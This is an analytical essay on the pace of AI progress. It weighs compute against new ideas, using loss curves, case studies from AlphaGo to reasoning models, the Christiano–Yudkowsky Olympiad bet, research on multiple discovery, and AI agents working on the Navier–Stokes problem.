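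Some progress that comes from ideas gets counted as growth in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that as chips get faster and companies link more of them together, engineers have to work hard just to keep the chips busy. If they succeed, an outside observer sees only bigger training runs, with no change in efficiency, and attributes all of the progress to compute. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* replies that these gains are about twofold, not twentyfold, because large training runs have always achieved a similar share of the chips' top speed. This is useful evidence that the share has stayed steady, but it would also have stayed steady if the original argument were right.

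### What loss leaves out

After pretraining, developers now also train models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. Since 2024 they have used this on a large scale to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Jared Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

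Kaplan published Anthropic's losses after OpenAI published its own. The figures below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, by the Chinese outlet 机器之心 (2026). The capability index is Anthropic's version of the scale that Ho and colleagues developed. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their losses are not comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
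| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made mainly by enlarging the older design, had a clearly lower loss but scored below both. The MIT researchers excluded reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use to work out an answer. Their estimate of the role of scaling therefore left out the most important new method of the period. When they included the ten reasoning models they had found, compute accounted for less of the progress among the top models, though it was still the largest factor.

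Kaplan goes much further, writing that algorithmic progress has recently been so fast that it accounts for most of the growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. That is less than a fortieth of what Mertens and colleagues assume for GPT-4.5, yet the Claude models are far more capable. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any training run.

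METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data in 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the cause.

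Kaplan nevertheless calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because finding better methods takes many experiments. Developers also use it to generate training data and for reinforcement learning. His claim concerns the compute in a single training run, and a company could hold that constant while using more and more compute on the experiments that precede it. Someone who counted those experiments would give compute more credit than Kaplan does for the same progress.

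### One large idea or many small ones

Reasoning models are the best recent test of how a new idea affects the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend of leading models' capability in April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models appeared. The rate of improvement nearly doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their method raises false alarms in an average of 38 per cent of trials on artificial data, but METR found a similar acceleration in the length of the tasks that models can complete.

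The new idea, reasoning, produced only a small jump by the formula AI Impacts uses for bridges and ships. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 2.16 on the scale in September 2024, up from the 1.81 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in June. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken about a year instead of three months, so o1-mini was about nine months ahead. Reasoning mainly sped up later progress.

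In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist noticed in late 2026 that the acceleration of 2024 had happened only at OpenAI, whose pace of progress roughly doubled. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Nostalgebraist asks whether large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both accelerations. METR's researchers prefer another explanation for Anthropic's, which is that AI systems now do part of the research. If nostalgebraist is right, a single idea explains both accelerations, and a company can have such an idea for a year before a rival gets the full benefit.

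Progress in pretraining has also sped up, apparently without any single idea behind it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models, whose loss the company measures on its own unpublished code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI credits this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026). Capability gains have not sped up nearly as much, so a given drop in loss does not always bring the same gain in capability.

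The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), interprets the same data as showing that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. The company's large gains in those years came from its work after pretraining. When one source of progress slowed, another replaced it, so overall progress was much smoother than progress from either source.

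### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A model's abilities could change suddenly even when its loss fell smoothly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Arithmetic was a common example. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got few three-digit additions right, while the full 175-billion-parameter version got about 80 per cent right. Yudkowsky had this sort of change in mind when he wrote that many abilities seemed to appear at once.

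Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most such jumps are a mirage created by researchers' choice of measure. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p. It gets the whole number right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, this goes from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent, and at 0.99 it reaches 90 per cent. Steady improvement on each digit therefore barely changes the score for whole numbers at first, then raises it sharply. Schaeffer's group found that more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two harsh measures, one of which gives no credit for an answer that is almost right. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jumps mostly disappeared. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly.

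This reply is convincing about the networks but less reassuring about their effects. In many uses an answer has to be entirely correct, and a sum with one wrong digit is no use. A gentler measure helps people anticipate a jump only if they think to track it beforehand, as Fermi did with his neutron counts. Gentler measures also don't remove every jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then improved, even under measures that give partial credit.

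OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later made a similar claim about much stronger models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that loss is the best guide to AI's progress, and matches new abilities to the loss at which they appeared. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning. Major abilities in mathematics and in attacking and defending computer systems appeared below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and when it moved to a model at about 0.76, it began to get solutions to long-standing questions one after another.

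Research mathematics is an extremely harsh measure, because one false step can ruin a proof. If a proof has 200 steps and a model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the proof in 13 per cent of attempts. If it gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, it succeeds in 82 per cent. Schaeffer's explanation may well apply here, although the models did still solve the problems. Mowshowitz doubts that the lower loss caused the change, since OpenAI was improving everything else about its models at the same time. Pachocki's account has no comparison that could settle this, such as a model with the lower loss whose later training used the older methods.

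Pachocki admits that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted it. Scaling laws forecast the loss but not the abilities that come with it. They also do not show how far the loss can fall, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki lists this unknown minimum among the weaknesses of his measure. He expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but cannot say what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. The company's best internal model stood at 0.732 in November 2026. At that year's rate of improvement, the loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

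## AI advances cited as sudden breakthroughs

Averages over hundreds of models can hide a single large jump, so the advances that people cite as breakthroughs are worth examining individually. The main questions are what was new, how much more the developers spent than others had, and how far the results departed from the earlier trend. Board games are the easiest place to start because they already have a precise scale of playing strength.

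### AlphaGo and its successors

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points, and no computer can check more than a tiny fraction of the possible games. Since 2006 the best programs had used Monte Carlo tree search, which tests promising moves by playing many fast, partly random games to the end and counting the wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced DeepMind's AlphaGo, which added two neural networks to this search. A policy network proposes moves, and a value network estimates who will win from a given position. In October 2015 AlphaGo won all five formal games against the European champion, Fan Hui. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles.

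Others were already combining networks with search. Programmers began trying deep networks on Go in late 2014, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Just before the match against Lee, Miles Brundage pointed out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that one or two researchers at Facebook had used such networks to raise their program by two or three grades within months.

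DeepMind spent far more than its rivals. It had 15 to 20 people on the project, and the largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips (GPUs). Brundage could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, though Facebook's used 64 GPUs. With a single GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the best existing programs. Extra hardware alone raised its Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. On the Elo scale, a player who is d points ahead can expect to win a share of games equal to

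1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

which is about 76 per cent for a lead of 200 points and 99 per cent for 800.

Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the leading programs, had expected a win over a top professional to take another decade. But in 2011 another programmer, Hiroshi Yamashita, extended the trend in playing strength and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was only a year too early. Christiano made a similar calculation in September 2021. Programs had improved by about one grade a year since 1980, and the AlphaGo that beat Fan was four or five grades better than the best programs of 2012, roughly in line with that trend.

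The bigger change came after the famous match. The ratings below come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017). TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

| Version | Date | Elo rating | Hardware used to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
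| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. Its single network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result. A search guided by the network runs 1,600 simulations and arrives at better move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the result z is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p,

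plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first part improves the forecast of the winner, and the second moves the network's own choices towards those of the search. A better network makes the next search stronger, which in turn gives the network better moves to learn from. AlphaGo Zero began with random play, overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 after three days. Its rating climbed smoothly the whole time, so this was a gradual improvement that happened to take three days.

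Design changes explain much of AlphaGo Zero's 1,446-point gain over AlphaGo Lee. Silver and colleagues tested two of these changes separately. Switching to a newer type of network, borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. In their DeepMind post *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credit the new algorithm for the program's strength and efficiency.

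AlphaGo Zero was efficient at playing, but its training took a huge amount of compute. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the 4.9 million practice games in the three-day training run required some 1.6 trillion simulations. The strongest version trained for 40 days. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts its training compute at 300,000 times that of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The new idea, learning without human games, was valuable largely because it removed a limit on scaling. AlphaGo Zero could use more compute to generate more games, so its training data wasn't limited to the games people had played.

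Christiano estimated that AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken sixteen years instead of five, which put AlphaGo Zero eleven years ahead of trend. After allowing for hardware and for the way self-play inflates ratings, he settled on about ten years, which was twice his first guess and right at AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched for a measure that made the past look predictable, and said that going from strong amateur to top professional in four years had seemed like a huge leap. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed.

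Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what the jump in Go performance implied. Yudkowsky saw it as a case of a little new technology breaking a trend, while Christiano thought Go had been easy to improve because hardly anyone had spent money on it. Christiano agreed that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI systems improved AI the way AlphaGo Zero improved at Go, but he didn't expect that in a field as crowded as AI research.

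Chess provides a partial test of Christiano's explanation, because programmers had worked on it since the early days of computing. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied the same DeepMind method to chess. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years. This fits Christiano's explanation, but the ratings don't include AlphaZero, because they come from a Swedish association that tests programs anyone can buy or download, and DeepMind never released AlphaZero.

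### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, tests how well programs can predict it. The organisers give teams the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes are still unpublished. To get the main score, they calculate the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, then average the four results. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.)

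Progress largely stopped between 2002 and 2016, as Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, recall. They helped judge the 2020 contest. For the hardest proteins, those that resemble no known structure, Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, give these median scores for the best team:

| Contest | Median score, hardest proteins |
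|---|---|
| 2016 | about 40 |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | 58.9 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87 |

How sudden AlphaFold 2's 28-point gain was depends on where the trend starts. The score rose by about 9.5 points a year from 2016 to 2018. At that rate the gain would have taken three years, so AlphaFold 2 was only one year ahead. It was decades ahead if the trend includes the fourteen flat years before 2016. The 2018 gain also came partly from the wider field. Several leading groups had adopted deep learning, and DeepMind's first AlphaFold gave the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins.

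DeepMind was far ahead of the other entrants in the 2020 protein structure prediction contest. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold 2, compared with 2.8 for the next best of the 146 entries. Other groups had also made major improvements, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* notes, but their predictions were still less accurate than some laboratory work requires. Lupas's group had failed for almost a decade to interpret its X-ray data on one protein. AlphaFold 2's prediction, which scored about 80, was accurate enough to solve the structure. The runners-up, at about 55, had the general shape right but too many details wrong.

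DeepMind had completely redesigned AlphaFold. The 2018 version predicted distances between pairs of amino acids, and a separate procedure then searched for a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 produces the positions of the atoms directly, so DeepMind could train the entire system to make the final shape accurate. It compares the protein with related ones from other species, passes information back and forth between that comparison and its map of amino acid pairs, and refines its answer several times. When Jumper and colleagues removed the components one by one, they found that many different mechanisms contributed, so Yudkowsky's description of many secret sauces in one place was accurate. Some of the ideas had precursors. After the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi had proposed training the whole system together, and the attention mechanism came from language processing.

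AlphaFold 2 took modest compute to train. One training run used 128 TPU cores for about eleven days, which even at full speed would be at most about a fortieth of the computation used to train GPT-3. The data, however, had taken decades and billions of dollars of public money to collect. By 2020, laboratories had published around 175,000 protein structures that anyone could use. This was a data overhang that a better design could use all at once.

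AlphaFold 2 is harder for Christiano to explain than AlphaGo. People had worked on predicting protein structures for half a century, and many groups were competing. He could answer that most entrants were small academic groups and that no company of DeepMind's size had seriously tried before. Progress has since nearly stopped again, apparently because little is left to gain. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports a small improvement for single proteins in 2022 and almost none in 2024, and suggests the predictions now agree with experiments about as closely as they can.

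### The transformer and GPT-3

Attention lets a network select which parts of its input to combine. Bouatta and colleagues trace it to 2014, when machine translation researchers added it to recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, a network with attention as its main component.

Each token in a transformer produces three lists of numbers: a query (what it is looking for), a key (what it offers) and a value (the information it passes on). The network multiplies one token's query by another's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score s. The weight it gives to token j is

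exp(s_j) ÷ Σ exp(s),

where the sum runs over all the tokens it can attend to. In "The dog chased the ball until it burst", the query of "it" should match the key of "ball". If "ball" scores 2, "dog" scores 0 and the other words don't matter, "ball" gets a weight of 0.88 and "dog" 0.12. The network then adds up the values in those proportions. (In practice it also divides the scores by a constant to keep them from growing too large.) No token has to wait for the one before it during training, so chips can process a whole passage at once.

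The first transformers were small, and their advantage over older designs was modest. The larger of the two main versions trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German translation test, about two points better than the previous best. Gundlach's experiments showed that the advantage widened as models grew, but achieving it required building larger models. OpenAI released its first GPT in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and the public noticed only when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The five years from the first transformers to ChatGPT were quick compared with the development of steam power, but they gave anyone following the research plenty of time to see what was coming.

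GPT-3 was an enlarged GPT-2 with very little that was new. It had ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model of its kind. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, by Tom Brown and colleagues, reports that loss fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.048, so a hundredfold increase in compute reduces loss by about a fifth. GPT-3's loss was close to this trend.

GPT-3 surprised people because it could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. GPT-2 had shown a weak form of this ability. On one set of factual questions, GPT-2 got about 4 per cent right, while GPT-3 got about 15 per cent right without examples and about 30 per cent with them. In 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano how he would measure the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether that measure would capture the change people felt. Christiano answered that spending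 a hundred times more is a lot of progress, and that GPT-3 was "still really dumb". They agreed that it wasn't yet very useful. Yudkowsky compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of situations, which would have almost no economic value.

GPT-3 was unusual for how much OpenAI was willing to spend on it. When a company suddenly increases its budget tenfold, its model can perform much better than the trend over time predicts, yet exactly as well as the trend in compute predicts. Forecasters who looked only at dates would have been surprised, even though the scaling law held.

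### Reasoning models

The reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in September 2024 also had precursors. By 2022 researchers knew that language models do better at arithmetic and logic when asked to write out their steps, and Go programs had long used extra calculation during play. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without search. A few seconds of search per move raised the rating by 2,130 points, to 5,185.

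OpenAI's advance with o1 was to train the model's written reasoning with large-scale reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students, GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems. The new model solved 74 per cent in a single attempt, and 83 per cent when it gave the most common answer from 64 attempts. OpenAI also published graphs showing that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used, both for reinforcement learning and for answering questions. Developers could now scale the time a model spends on a problem as well as the model's size and training data.

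The extra cost was small at first. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, and later reported that teaching it to reason had cost $294,000, compared with almost $6 million to train the language model it started from. These figures leave out failed experiments and salaries, but they suggest another overhang, since existing models already contained much of the knowledge that reasoning could use. An experimental version of R1 improved its score on the same exam from 16 to 71 per cent during training.

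On Ho's scale of general capability, the first reasoning models were only about nine months ahead, although OpenAI's exam results make the advance look larger. Reasoning helps most with problems that take many steps, so the gain looks smaller on a scale that averages 38 tests. DeepSeek caught up in only four months, so the new idea gave OpenAI a short lead.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a bet that would test their theories. They settled on one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Christiano published the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win a gold medal in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 per cent chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put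 the chance of gold at at least 16 per cent. According to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano later specified that the AI had to exist before the contest, not just by the end of 2025.

Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* reported that no AI had yet reached gold. Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system, had solved four of the six problems in 2024, earning silver and falling one point short of gold. The best general-purpose language models could solve two of six problems in a similar American contest. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general reasoning model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Christiano confirmed that he had lost his bet.

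His other prediction was correct. Both models failed on the sixth problem, which counted as the hardest under his rules. AlphaProof had solved the sixth problem in 2024, but under his rules the third problem counted as the hardest that year, because it was about combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and the sixth was about algebra. AlphaProof had failed on the third.

The gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so it is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have gained only log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano first suggested that someone who had trusted both men equally might now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. He then agreed with a reader that this would be unreasonable, because both men had thought about the question for only a few hours. Yudkowsky had also considered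 a gold medal unlikely.

Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 per cent, because it would suggest that progress depends more on how hard people try than on smooth scaling. But he also said that the result would be weak evidence about whether trends can be extrapolated, since automated theorem proving hardly had a trend, and about crowded fields, since theorem proving had attracted little investment. Yudkowsky complained that the bet came about only after he had named several things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Those predictions would have tested the two views better, but they may take decades to settle.

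Christiano's forecast was wrong, but mathematical ability did not obviously jump. AI won silver, one point short of gold, a year before it won gold. Progress was faster than either man had thought likely, and how it happened fits neither theory neatly. General language models won gold using a new method on top of years of scaling, whereas a contest juror who commented on the bet in 2022 had imagined an AI earning enough points with dedicated solvers for geometry and equations. School contests are no longer a hard test, since by November 2026 OpenAI's internal models were solving long-standing research problems, as Pachocki has described.

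### The cases side by side

The largest departures from earlier trends were in Go and protein folding, where DeepMind brought new designs and a much larger team to fields made up of small groups. The transformer has had the widest effects of these advances, though its first results were among the least dramatic. No single missing idea immediately produced the full effect in any of these cases. They are weak evidence about whether a future advance could come as a surprise, because people chose them for their fame and none of them amounted to transformative AI.

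| Advance | What was new | Extra spending | Departure from the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015–16 | Policy and value networks inside a known search method | Far more staff and processors than rivals | Small; a 2011 forecast was one year off |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Learning from self-play alone; a better network | Less hardware to play, enormous compute to train | About ten years ahead, by Christiano's estimate |
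| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Many design changes, trained together | Modest compute; decades of public data | One year ahead of the 2016–18 trend, decades ahead of the one before |
| Transformer, 2017 | Attention as the main component | Very little at first | About two points on a translation test; wide effects after years of scaling |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Almost nothing | Ten times the parameters of any earlier model of its kind | None in loss; a surprise in use |
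| Reasoning models, 2024 | Large-scale reinforcement learning on long written reasoning | Small at first, then growing | About nine months ahead overall, much more in mathematics |

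## Whether new ideas can be had by scaling research

In Go and protein folding, the new designs came from a laboratory with far more people and money than its rivals. If a larger search finds ideas sooner, people can get a missing idea by paying for more research. That would count against the secret sauce argument that ideas and scale are separate inputs, and that money can enlarge a design but can't supply the insight that makes it work.

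### Several inventors at once

Many inventions have had more than one inventor. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s (Brian Potter, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*). Ogburn and Thomas (1922) collected 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, whoever makes it, although nobody can know it in advance. They asked of one case, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kevin Kelly, 2010).

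The sociologist Robert Merton went further. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he held that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. He pointed to scientists' concern for priority, arguing that they hurry because they expect someone else to make the same discovery. In the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary of Merton's view, a single discovery is one that others would have made if the winner had not got there first.

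That claim is hard to refute, because even a missing second discovery counts as a sign that one was coming. Merton had better evidence in Henry Cavendish, who left many of his eighteenth-century results unpublished. Other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing about his work. Merton (1963) also remarked that scholars had often rediscovered the theory itself.

A common objection is that the inventions listed as the same were often different. Ogburn and Thomas give five claimants for the steamboat. Jouffroy ran a boat on a French river in 1783, Rumsey's boat of 1787 moved by pumping water out of its stern, and Fulton's paddle steamer began carrying passengers in 1807. Counting these as one simultaneous invention means ignoring the 24 years between Jouffroy's boat and Fulton's, and Rumsey's different method of propulsion.

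The light bulb raises the same difficulty. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly cites a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. Joseph Swan and Edison both made carbon glow in a vacuum, but Swan's early lamps used a thick rod with low resistance, while Edison chose a thin filament with high resistance. A lamp of power P and resistance R draws a current of √(P/R), so a hundred times the resistance cuts the current tenfold, and the same supply wires then waste a hundredth as much power. Edison's design, unlike Swan's, was therefore ready to be scaled, because one station could light a whole district without needing too much copper.

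Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* raises a separate problem with lists of cases, which show that multiple discovery is possible but not how common it is. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to measure its frequency across more than 40 million journal articles. They looked for papers that independently displaced the same older work in later citations, and found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples. Their test treats two papers as equivalent if they replace the same predecessor. But a scientific method can have more than one possible replacement, so some of their multiples may be different ideas that displaced the same work.

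If researchers often make the same discovery independently, some extra research is wasted. Suppose the number of independent discoverers of each idea that is ripe for discovery follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The chance that nobody finds a given idea is then e^(−μ).

| Average number of discoverers | Nobody finds it | One finds it | Two or more find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
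| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 91% |

Doubling the research effort from the first row to the second raises the share of ideas found by little more than a third, from 63 to 86 per cent. Doubling it again adds only about an eighth. Li and colleagues found that real discoveries are spread more unevenly than in this calculation. A few ideas attract a great many discoverers, which would waste even more effort.

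The history of multiple independent discoveries makes it less likely that one AI group could find a missing idea and keep it to itself for decades. But the idea could still take effect abruptly. Teams in Paris and New York both found in early 1939 that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons, and the bomb that followed was still one of the most abrupt advances on record. Scaling research also can't produce an idea whose preconditions are missing; for example, no amount of funding would have produced a transistor in 1800.

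### The production of ideas

Economists describe the growth of knowledge with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In one common form it is

growth rate of A = a × S^λ × A^(−β),

where A is the level of technology, S is research effort and a is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to improve technology by a given percentage as technology advances. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers produces steady exponential growth. If β is above zero, the same researchers produce slower and slower growth, and keeping growth steady requires ever more of them. In that case

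growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of S ÷ β.

Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this in several industries. For computer chips, they divided companies' total research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took roughly eighteen times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. There were about 21 doublings in that time, so each needed on average about 14 per cent more research effort than the last. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2.

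Chips are a favourable case. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity grew no faster. They estimate β at about 3, so each doubling of productivity takes roughly eight times as much effort as the last. New fields opened as old ones ran out of ideas, but the figures for the whole economy include both, so the new fields did not open fast enough to make up for the decline.

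The decline in research productivity is probably due in part to researchers trying the easier ideas first and duplicating each other's work. Another likely reason is that they have to learn more before they can do original work, so they start later and specialise more narrowly. But the size of the decline depends on the unit. Doubling the number of transistors on Intel's first processor, released in 1971, meant adding 2,300, while doubling the number on a 2014 processor meant adding billions. Measured by transistors added per researcher, chip research became far more productive. Percentage growth is the better measure if users care about proportional gains, as computer buyers seem to.

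The formula has a more serious limit for this argument, because A combines every kind of improvement. The same spending might produce a thousand refinements or one new principle. Bloom's results show that more spending can produce more progress, at a rising cost, but they don't show that a laboratory can find a particular missing idea by hiring enough people.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

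With AI systems, a company can now enlarge its research effort a hundredfold within days. The most striking attempt to find new ideas this way concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can when a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

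OpenAI began on 1 September with all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. It asked separate groups of AI agents to prove and to disprove that fluids always stay smooth. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used another AI tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. If all of them had worked the whole time, their work would have taken a single agent about a hundred years.

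Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the Navier–Stokes computation at several million dollars. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that another internal OpenAI model had solved ten open problems a month earlier for about $2,000 in total. Navier–Stokes cost at least ten thousand times as much as the average for those ten, and OpenAI used a stronger model for it. The company had tried other major problems in August without success, but had spent little on each.

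The agents started from a strategy worked out by the Spanish mathematician Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his adviser, Diego Córdoba. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation departed from the computer-assisted methods that dominated the field. The two combined infinitely many layers, each a smooth solution, so that the total develops a singularity, but the total force also stopped being smooth. A simpler sum shows how this can happen. The waves 2^(−n) × sin(4ⁿx) shrink as n grows, so their sum is finite, but their steepest slopes are 2ⁿ and grow without limit. The AI systems appear to have supplied the remaining step, which was to build a singularity while keeping the force smooth.

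Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced AI-assisted proofs of related results, starting from the same strategy. Buckmaster suggests that OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of their unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen any of it (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career*; OpenAI's own account). The case resembles one of Merton's multiples, except that the two efforts were not independent, since OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour of a solution prompted it to start. Knowing that a problem is within reach helps in deciding where to send 10,000 agents. Terence Tao also wrote just before the announcement, in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, that experts now widely expected such a singularity to be possible.

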